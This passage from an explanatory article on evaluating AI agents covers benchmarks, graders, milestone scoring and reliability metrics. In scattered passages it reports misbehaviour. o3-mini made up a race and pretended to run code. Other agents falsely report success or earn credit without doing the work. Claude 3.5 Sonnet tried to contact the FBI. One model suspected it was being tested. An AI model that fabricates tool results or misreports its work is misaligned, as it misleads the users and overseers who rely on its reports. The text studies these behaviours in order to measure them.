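| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the value, useful message | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Saw the value, placebo | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Succeeded, useful message | 82 of 87 (94%) | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| Succeeded, placebo | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
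| Succeeded after seeing the value, all runs | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

For the older model, the useful message and the placebo led to different results on 32 instances, and on 29 of these only the run with the useful message saw the value. If the message made no difference, each of the 32 would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3, in either direction, would be

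2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2^32 ≈ 0.0000026

The success rate after exposure normally overstates a model's ability, because the runs that get that far may be the easier ones. The useful message largely removes this problem for the older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all runs that received the message reached exposure, and 86 of those 88 exposed runs succeeded. The model could reuse the value, and its main difficulty was finding it.

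The newer model had a different problem. It saw the value in nearly every placebo run but finished fewer than half of them. The message that helped the older model made the newer one less likely to see the value, by 19 instances to 1. Its success rate was also lower with the message, though this could be chance (p = 0.08). A diagnosis made on one model may be wrong for its successor, even on the same task.

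Shao and colleagues don't establish why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed later on. The 36% depends on reuse, but also on whether the agent learns how the next service works and completes the eight actions between seeing the value and using it. The researchers allowed 1,024 tokens per reply and stopped a run after 12 consecutive incorrectly formatted commands. These limits might also have contributed to the failures, for example if the newer model writes longer replies.

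The overall success rate is still just as important to a user, since the airline's customers don't care whether the agent failed before or after the difficult part. Exposure matters for explaining a failure or claiming that the agent lacks a particular ability, and such a claim requires both numbers.

### Work with no natural end

Running a business has no natural endpoint, unlike changing a flight booking, which ends when the customer has the new flight. The evaluator therefore has to track performance over time and decide when to stop measuring.

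In the original Vending-Bench, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. On average, its sales stopped for good on day 102, about four fifths of the way through a run. The other models' sales also stopped before the end of a run, on average.

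In its shortest run, Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It announced that the business was closed, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. That run provides evidence about getting started, but almost none about whether Sonnet could have kept a working business going for months.

Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages rather than after a set number of simulated days, which makes some of the comparisons misleading. The model o3-mini averaged a net worth of $907 and beat the one human participant, who reached $844, partly because it had more days to trade. The person played for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, gaining about $5.10 a day. On average, o3-mini's sales stopped after 86 days, so its runs lasted at least that long and it gained at most $4.70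 a day.

Version 2 fixes the length of a run at one year. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Scores have risen substantially. The highest balance so far is $16,484, which Google DeepMind reports for Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. The order of the top two is uncertain because the $969 gap between them is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

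Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Carbon reached roughly a quarter of that amount. But nobody has checked the estimate by playing through the full year.

Backlund and Petersson chose easy subtasks so that differences in score would mostly reflect whether a model stayed coherent. Andon Labs now finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and also buy at good prices, either by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. Among models that stay active all year, the balance increasingly measures skill at buying.

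Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came only 12th, with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the results. The model placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It also had trouble with memory and suspected throughout that it was in a test. A balance alone can't separate these causes, but a monthly chart of sales, prices paid and tool use would at least distinguish a business that declined from one that was never very profitable.

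The length of the test can reverse what counts as good performance. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a version with real money, in which three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), the businesses ran for just over three days and all 15 lost money. In the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost an average of $89 and made no sales, while those run by Anthropic's model lost an average of $203 and made 11 sales. Astra therefore won, although an agent that spent nothing would have lost less.

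In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that does nothing goes bankrupt before the year is over, because the daily fee uses up its starting $500 in 250 days. A designer can check whether an agent could do well by doing nothing by working out in advance what an idle agent would score.

### Capability as a curve over resources

When a task has no natural end, the score depends on when the evaluator stops the run. This is also true of tasks that do have an end, since an agent may fail only because it ran out of time or tokens. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report on an expert workshop, that developers can often improve results on agent tasks just by using more tokens. A score at a single budget doesn't show how much the agent would gain from a larger one.

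METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, was an early attempt to compare people and agents at several time budgets. According to Backlund and Petersson's summary, models gained far less from extra time than people did. They built Vending-Bench partly to see whether the same would hold on simple tasks, and models did stall on it in 2025. The best models of 2026 no longer do, which shows that they can stay active for longer, but doesn't show whether extra time now helps them as much as it helps people on research. METR has since included RE-Bench tasks in its larger test suite, and it checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

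The slope of the curve can matter as much as its height. Suppose an evaluator tests two agents on rebooking cancelled flights and gives them token budgets from 1 million to 64 million. Write x for the number of times the budget has doubled from 1 million. Suppose the success rates, in percent, follow two straight lines over this range:

Agent A: 40 + 4x

Agent B: 16 + 12x

| Token budget | Agent A | Agent B |
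| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 40% | 16% |
| 2 million | 44% | 28% |
| 4 million | 48% | 40% |
| 8 million | 52% | 52% |
| 16 million | 56% | 64% |
| 32 million | 60% | 76% |
| 64 million | 64% | 88% |

Agent A might start moving passengers at once, while B first reads every booking and works out a plan. The lines cross where 40 + 4x = 16 + 12x, so x = 3 and the budget is 8 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only at 2 million would find A better by 16 points, and one who tested only at 32 million would find B better by the same margin. Both results would be correct for the budget tested, but neither would show much about performance at 128 million, where B's line would reach 100% if it continued, though it would presumably flatten before then.

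The crossing point also depends on which resource the evaluator counts. Suppose A costs $2 per million tokens and B costs $8. When both get the same number of tokens, B is ahead from 8 million onwards, but at that point A has cost $16 and B $64. If both get the same amount of money instead, they perform equally well at $128, which buys 64 million tokens for A and 16 million for B. An airline that cares about its bill would therefore prefer A for budgets below $128.

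Cost also matters on real leaderboards. Andon Labs calculates that a simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and that Sol gets 93% of Astra's score. If each business had to pay its own model fees, Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381. However, these figures compare different models, each at the amount it happened to spend. A curve like the one in the table requires running the same agent at several budgets.

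An evaluator can get such a curve by running the agent separately at each budget. It takes less compute to run the agent once with the largest budget and record its score at each smaller amount along the way. The single run works if the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that does know may plan accordingly. For example, B might skip the long planning stage if it knew it had only 2 million tokens. Its score at 2 million tokens in the longer run would then understate what it can do with that budget, so the evaluator needs separate runs.

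### Fixing and reporting the setup

Since the scaffold is part of the agent, evaluators reporting a result need to identify the scaffold as precisely as the model. Gu divides an agent into the model and five other parts: the memory store, the software that decides what the model sees at each step, the routing of work to tools and helper agents, the control loop, and the checks on actions before they take effect. An evaluator can change or switch off most of these five separately, so a scaffold's name and version may not be enough to identify it if someone has altered its settings.

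Evaluators then have to choose between one scaffold for all models and the best one for each. Backlund and Petersson gave every model the same basic loop, because a more elaborate scaffold might favour some models over others. METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Without that separation, the adjustments could be fitted to the test. METR's approach is a form of elicitation, so it suits claims about a model's best performance.

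Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, a record of how well agents write Android software, is a reasonable example of how to report a result. It lists the model and scaffold together, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum setting in Claude Code. The pass rate on 30 tasks is 40%, with a likely range of 24% to 56%. A full set took 70.7 hours and cost $1,575, or about 2.4 hours and $52 per task. Reporting time and cost alongside the pass rate lets readers see that the agent is slow and expensive.

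The report should also list every limit that can end a run and how many runs each one ended. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds 60 times, finishes with a wrong result 15 times, gives up 5 times and hits the token limit 20 times. With a larger token budget, its success rate could be from 60% to 80%. If no run had hit the limit, more tokens would be unlikely to help.

Evaluators need to count crashes in the testing software separately. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. Shao and colleagues kept crashed runs on record without replacing them, then checked the two extreme cases: the model would have seen the value in all five crashed placebo runs, or in none of them. In both cases, the message still had a clear effect on the older model. Their method loses some data, but it prevents an evaluator from rerunning the failures and keeping the successes.

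Human help is easy to overlook because it can be as small as one sentence. In the original Vending-Bench, an automatic message told the model to keep going whenever it replied without using a tool. This helped with the very ability the test was meant to measure, so readers need to know about it. The experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash shows that even accurate advice can hurt performance, so an evaluator can't assume that a model would score no higher without help. If staff at the airline step in during a test, the report should give the wording, the timing and the number of runs affected, and list the success rate of the unaided runs separately.

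## Scoring the result, the stages and the path

When a run ends, a grader scores it. The airline's specification requires the right booking and forbids certain ways of getting it, so its grader has to check more than the database. Evaluators commonly use five methods, and each scores the four attempts at the booking change differently.

- A *final-state check* compares the database at the end of the run with the correct one.
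- *Milestone scoring* counts the checkable intermediate states that the agent reached. The milestones here are reading the reservation, finding the evening flight, getting a yes to the listed details, and moving the booking.
- A *weighted rubric* awards points for separate criteria. This one gives 40 points for the right final booking, 30 for a yes before every write, 20 for reading the reservation before any change, and 10 for a true report to the customer.
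- *Path rules* must hold at every step. Here the agent may not write to the database before it has read the reservation, or before it has a yes.
- A *reference path* is a known correct run, here the six actions of the clean one. The strictest comparison requires the same actions in the same order.

| Run | Final state | Milestones | Weighted rubric | Path rules | Exact match with reference path |
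| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | pass | 4 of 4 | 100 | pass | pass |
| Reversed charge | pass | 4 of 4 | 70 | fail | fail |
| Lucky | pass | 3 of 4 | 80 | fail | fail |
| Missing write | fail | 3 of 4 | 50 | pass | fail |

The run with the missing write passes the path rules, because an agent that never writes can't write too early. An agent that ignored every customer would also pass, so path rules need to be paired with an outcome check. The reversed charge gets full marks on milestones because the agent did eventually get consent. The lucky run scores higher than the reversed charge on the rubric only because consent carries more points than the lookup. If those two weights were swapped, the lucky run would score 70 and the reversed charge 80.

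The exact match rejects all three flawed runs, but it would also reject an agent that harmlessly searched for flights before opening the reservation. The airline's specification, which requires the right final state and compliance with the path rules, also passes only the clean run but lets the agent do its lookups in either order.

### What the final state can settle

A final-state check doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done. For this reason, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, uses data from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Final-state checks also take few resources to run and always give the same run the same score.

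Graders can still reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked "96.12" as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

Graders can also accept bad work. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the points along the way, a driving route passes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, gives this example and describes checks for both kinds of error. Two people completed each task from start to finish. The builders then ran several leading agents and read the runs for solutions the task's writer hadn't thought of, including ways to earn credit without doing the work.

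### Credit for unfinished work

AgentBoard, a collection of multi-step tests from 2024, added a *progress rate* so that an agent that nearly finishes a task scores higher than one that never starts. People wrote subgoals for each task, and in its simplest form the measure is

progress = subgoals reached / subgoals in the task

averaged over all tasks. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends the idea to agents that talk with a user. Each subgoal becomes a short written note, such as "the agent told the customer the fare difference", and a language model judges whether the run satisfies it. The evaluator can then set a threshold above which a run counts as a success. At a threshold of 0.75, all four airline runs would succeed, including the one that left the customer on the wrong flight.

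*OSWorld 2.0* applies partial credit to much longer work. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and each has about 27 checkpoints. The grader checks all of them in the final state, so the agent can reach them in any order. This is still outcome scoring, because it measures how much of the job is done but not how the agent did it.

The best agent in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). Partial credit is useful for detecting progress on tasks that are still too hard, but it is a poor guide to how much finished work an agent will deliver, since an expense claim that is filled in but not submitted won't be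 reimbursed.

Some tasks have a fixed order. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents on security challenges by adding up the checkpoints they reach, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on a machine. Unlike most office tasks, each challenge has a single solution path, so the checkpoints are unlikely to penalise an agent for solving it another way.

### Multiplying the stages

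Milestones can also help to estimate how often an agent would complete a whole task. Suppose the airline's task of moving 150 passengers from a cancelled flight has three stages: listing everyone's constraints, drawing up a valid seating plan, and entering it without error. The evaluator tests each stage separately, always from a correct starting state. The agent succeeds at the first in 90% of runs, at the second in 60% and at the third in 50%. The estimate for the whole task is then

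P(success) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 to test for dangerous capabilities, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Agents rarely complete such tasks, so their success rate is hard to estimate from full runs. If a task has two stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task 1% of the time, and 100 full runs have a 37% chance of containing no success at all. The standard error of an estimate from 100 full runs is about 1 percentage point, as large as the success rate itself. Running each stage 100 times and multiplying the two pass rates lowers the standard error to about 0.43 points. This takes roughly the same amount of compute, because each run covers only part of the task.

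The method gives an upper bound on the chance of success even when every run fails. In a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, using a 97.5% Bayesian bound that assumed all success rates were equally likely at the start. Under the same assumption, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would have given a weaker bound of about 9%.

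That extra strength comes from assuming that every success passes through all the milestones in order and that the prepared starting states resemble those the agent would reach by itself. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, later found that milestone estimates tend to understate success on realistic tasks.

The main reason is that realistic tasks can be completed in more than one way. In the rebooking example, the agent reaches the second stage in 90% of runs and draws up a bad seating plan in 40% of those, or 36% of all runs. Multiplying the stage success rates treats all of these runs as failures. But suppose the booking software rejects overfull flights, and the agent then repairs the plan in a third of these runs. If half of the repaired runs finish, they add 0.36 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.06, so the true success rate is 33% rather than the 27% obtained by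 multiplying.

*Imaging-101* (2026), which tests coding agents on reconstructing images from scientific measurements, provides data on such repairs. It tested the agent's plan and program modules separately, then ran the whole task. On 22 tasks the plan was sound but the modules failed their tests, and the agent still completed 8 of them in the full run. On another 22, both the plan and the modules were wrong, and the agent completed 3. Taken strictly, the product would predict no successes in either group. In a full run, however, the agent saw error messages and poor images, and could use them to correct itself. On 7 tasks the agent passed both separate tests, but it completed only 5 of these in the full run.

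Multiplying the stages' pass rates also underestimates the overall success rate when the same runs tend to go well at every stage. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages when the customer speaks clearly and fails otherwise, and half of customers speak clearly. Testing the stages separately gives a pass rate of 0.5 for each, and so a product of 0.25. But the same customers speak clearly at both stages, so the agent completes half of all requests.

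Errors in the other direction are possible. A prepared seating plan is likely to be tidier than one the agent wrote itself, which makes the last stage easier in the test than in a full run. (The two factors that Shao and colleagues multiplied, for finding a value and then using it, came from the same complete runs, so their product equals the observed success rate and has neither problem.)

In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they may falsely reassure people. A bound on the chance of success in one attempt also doesn't cover an agent that keeps trying. Using the "Implement paper" record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single stages the agent could make before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was below 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back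 to the start, and 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has already passed. Both figures still rely on the assumptions about routes and starting states.

An evaluator who can complete enough full runs to see some successes should therefore estimate the success rate from those runs, and use the stage tests to find where the agent is weak.

### Rules for the path

An agent can miss some requirements without changing the final state. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank about an unauthorised transaction. If the bank also wants the complaint in writing, American banking rules require it to say so and give an address. If two agents file identical disputes but only one gives this notice, the database ends up the same, although the customer who wasn't told may never send the letter.

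Yu and colleagues built 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. They wrote 53 rule cards, each linking a legal requirement to the evidence in the log that would show the agent had followed it. Code checks permissions and the order of steps, such as whether the customer confirmed the details before the filing. A language model judges wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the rules.

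The reliability of the second figure depends partly on the judge. Of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but failed on process, 329 failed only the judge's check. An expert reviewed 120 runs and found 27 compliant. The judge passed 23 of these and 10 of the other 93. It was somewhat too lenient overall in this sample, so its errors probably don't explain the gap between the two figures. But the researchers had used the same 120 runs to develop the judge, and it may do worse on new ones.

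The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of judge, so a process score means little unless the evaluator publishes the rules behind it. In one set of 120 runs, GPT-5.4 could file requests itself instead of leaving that to the surrounding software, and 0.8% of the runs passed on both outcome and process. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the checks on how requests were filed, 18.3% passed.

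Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a similar test to τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They multiplied the ordinary success score by six checks, each worth 1 or 0:

gated success = success × c1 × c2 × c3 × c4 × c5 × c6

The checks cover whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A zero on any check fails the run, whereas in a weighted rubric good work elsewhere can make up for a violation.

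GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 60% to 44%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 40% to 9%. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that had succeeded but failed a check, and confirmed real violations in about 95% of them. They don't report reading the runs that passed every check, so the number of violations the checks missed is unknown.

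Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that misstates a fare rule in passing fails just like one that charges the wrong card. They suggest weighting violations by risk, but this would require choosing weights, which is also a problem with the rubric. The airline could instead apply the gate only to unauthorised charges and similar harms, and report lesser faults separately.

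Rubrics and path rules that need judgement work better when each part is graded separately. According to *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), the builders of Odysseys, a test of long web tasks, found that a judge agreed more closely with people when it graded separate checkpoints than when it graded a whole run at once. Anthropic similarly recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown".

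A more basic weakness of comparison with a reference path is that the reference may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that in nine of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the expected actions or other parts of the task conflicted with the written policy. Even a correct reference is usually better for diagnosis than for scoring. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses the accepted fix for each software bug to check whether an agent reached the relevant code, and reports this alongside the share of bugs fixed and the number of steps. Two of the agents it compares fixed 71.6% and 71.4% of the bugs, but took a median of 33 and 17 steps respectively. A team choosing between them would want to know about this difference, but need not fail the agent that took more steps.

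### Are outcomes enough?

On the results view, none of this should affect a capability score, because "a win is a win", a phrase Kirgis and colleagues use for a position they reject. Supporters of this view would say that success by an unforeseen route is itself a sign of capability, and that separate tests can look for serious mistakes. Anthropic's guide reports that its engineers found tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. It concludes that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

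The guide's example of a surprising solution doesn't quite support this, though. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. But τ²-bench judges success mainly by checking the database, so the model seems to have been penalised for an unexpected result rather than an unexpected path. Outcome scoring protects new solutions only if the designer has allowed for more than one good outcome.

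The opposing view is that a right answer can hide unreliable work. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) give examples such as skipped checks, outdated facts recalled from memory, and invented tool results. They propose a compliance score, which is the weighted share of yes answers to a checklist about the run. They tried it on 15 questions from GAIA, a test for research assistants, and five questions they wrote.

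One of the new questions asks for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. Three agents attempted it:

- GPT-4.1 got the right answer, 46, and a compliance score of 84. It lost points for adding up the drivers' scores itself instead of running code.
- GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance but picked the wrong drivers, so its answer was wrong.
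- o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, made up the next race, and pretended to run code to add the points. Its answer was also wrong.

GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini each answered 8 of the 20 questions correctly, but GPT-4.1-mini's average compliance was 70% on the GAIA questions and 80% on the new ones, while o3-mini's was 44% and 40%. So agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in compliance. Someone choosing between the two would need to know whether the more compliant agent would do better on other questions, but the study is too small to show this.

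The Formula 1 example also shows that a checklist can be too strict. GPT-4.1 added five small numbers correctly, apparently harming no one. Gritta and colleagues defend the deduction because the step was mandatory, but they don't argue that it should have been mandatory. An agent that falsely reports running code is different, because its user will trust the number more than the evidence warrants, even if the number is right.

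Kirgis and colleagues answer the "win is a win" argument by saying that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in practice, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment. The lucky airline run would have failed with a different ticket type. A defender of outcomes can reply that the evaluator should add some basic economy tickets to the test. This keeps the score tied to results, and it works well where the evaluator can foresee the change and has the budget for the extra runs. Long tasks have too many possible variations to test them all, but an evaluator can spot the weakness in a single run if the log shows a skipped lookup.

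More outcome tests also don't help when the agent owes someone the step itself, whatever the outcome. The agent must ask the airline's customer before charging them, and it must give the bank's customer the notice even if the dispute succeeds without it.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the refund to $100. Gritta and colleagues want checklist questions that leave room for different routes. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) takes a similar approach, with rules that state what the agent must check and which evidence it may use, but not in what order. If someone asks whether a report exists on a past incident, a correct "no" earns full credit only if the agent searched the places where the report would be.

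Both sides can therefore accept rules about what must never happen, and they mostly disagree about rules on how to proceed. The difference isn't just one of wording, since "read the reservation first" can also be put as "never change a booking you haven't read". It lies in how much each rule excludes:

path rule: for every write at step t, the customer said yes to it at some step before t

reference path: a1 = r1, a2 = r2, ..., aT = rT

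Here r1 to rT are the reference actions. The path rule excludes runs with an unapproved write and allows all others, while the reference path allows only one sequence of actions.

A step belongs in a statement of capability if someone is owed it or if success without it would depend on luck. The same two tests help to sort these rules. The customer is owed the question about payment, so a run should pass only if the agent follows the consent rule. Adding five numbers without a calculator wrongs nobody and doesn't depend on luck, so using the calculator belongs, at most, in the notes on how the agent works.

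## Repeating runs to measure reliability and error over many steps

A scoring method determines whether one run passes. The airline also needs to know whether the agent would pass again, since two runs of the same request can end differently even when nothing has changed.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setting, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different solutions.

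Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, didn't make scores much more consistent between runs. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% at its usual temperature and between 18.2% and 21.4% at zero. Its average score fell by 11 points, but the spread stayed almost as wide because the hardware's arithmetic still varies slightly from one run to the next.

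If two agents' scores each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A three-point lead from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. Averaging ten runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

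Running a task repeatedly lets evaluators estimate both *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k do. *pass@k* comes from code generation, where a programmer can generate many attempts and use tests to find one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench because a customer-service agent's failed attempts reach the customer.

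τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a hidden instruction tells the simulated customer who they are and what they want, in enough detail that the policy allows only one correct final database. A run passes if the database matches and the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. On a rerun the instruction stays the same but the customer may word things differently, so pass^k also tests whether the agent copes with small variations in the conversation.

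With n runs of a task and c successes, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

If a task has n = 8 runs, c = 6 successes and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four runs. Of these, 15 contain no failures, so pass^4 is 15/70 = 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and pass@4 is 1. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, because the observed rate is a noisy estimate from eight runs. Here it gives 0.75^4 = 0.32, which would be correct if 0.75 were the true rate. With a true rate of 0.75, however, this method would average 0.39 over many repetitions of the eight-run test, while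 counting groups of four would average the correct 0.32.

A single task still gives a very rough estimate. One more success in the eight runs would have raised pass^4 from 0.21 to 0.50, which is why the formula averages over many tasks.

In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Faulty tasks can also lower pass^k, and Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the airline half understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. The gap between passing single runs and passing every run persists in newer models. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each completed 45 audit workpapers eight times. The best model passed 69% of its runs, but passed 20 of the 45 workpapers (44%) all eight times.

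If every workpaper had been equally hard for that model, its pass^8 would have been 0.69^8, or about 5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking for a gap between the measured value and this kind of estimate, since a gap means that the runs share something, such as the task's difficulty or a cached state. The gap here most likely exists because some workpapers are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible.

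If each customer asks once, the share of customers an agent fails depends only on its average success rate, so a low pass^k doesn't by itself mean more unhappy customers. But suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of runs. One always handles three of four types of request and always fails the fourth, so its pass^8 is 75%. The other succeeds three times out of four on every type, so its pass^8 is 10%. The airline can have staff handle the type the first agent always fails, but it has no such remedy for the second agent, whose failures are spread across every type.

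### Errors over many steps

The same multiplication applies to the steps inside one run. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the run, then

P(success over T steps) = p^T

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. By the same formula, the longest task an agent can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. At s = 50%, that is 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a test of single steps would show this tenfold increase in task length as an improvement of less than one percentage point.

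Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents can repair errors, and an agent that is 99% accurate per step and repairs four in five of its errors leaves an unrepaired error on only 0.2% of steps. It would complete the 100-step task 82% of the time.

One error can also make later errors more likely. Suppose an agent enters 100 seat assignments with a 1% error rate, which rises to 5% after its first mistake. Its chance of making no mistakes is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the expected number of wrong seats is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. The increase therefore matters when the work is still usable with a few errors, or when someone has to find and fix them all.

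Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect by separating execution (carrying out steps) from planning (deciding which steps to take). They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to execute. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, kept its total correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

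To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, so an old error didn't make the next answer wrong. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long text, but not with their own errors.

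By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history was all correct or all wrong. But the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and what they wrote didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent that works from its own notes can't ignore its earlier work in this way. In a separate test with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

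Evidence on newer models comes from other tests, and much of it concerns earlier errors carried forward rather than new ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has models analyse data over many turns. Errors specific to long work, such as losing track of the current state of the analysis, made up 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong turns and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

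Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, produced this kind of error deliberately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, numbered the records in a ledger, and after about 100 records Serval raised one of the model's numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each later line would be correct, since the model added 1 every time. When each new message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Evaluators should score each step relative to the previous one to test whether errors lead to more errors, and against the correct answer to test whether the work is right.

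### A constant chance of failure

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a skilled person needs. The *hazard rate* is the chance of fatal failure in the next minute of such work, given no failure so far. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that it stays constant. Each agent then has a half-life, T50, the length of task it completes half the time, and its success rate on a task of length t is

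S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability s, solve for t:

t = T50 × log2(1/s)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours (240 minutes) would have an 80% horizon of 240 × 0.322, or about 77 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 240 × 0.0145, or about 3.5 minutes.

Ord tested the model against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. From the 50% figure, the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's March 2026 figures as about 55 and 20 minutes, and here the formula predicts 18 minutes at 80%. The first prediction is 4 minutes too high and the second about 2 minutes too low, which is consistent with noise.

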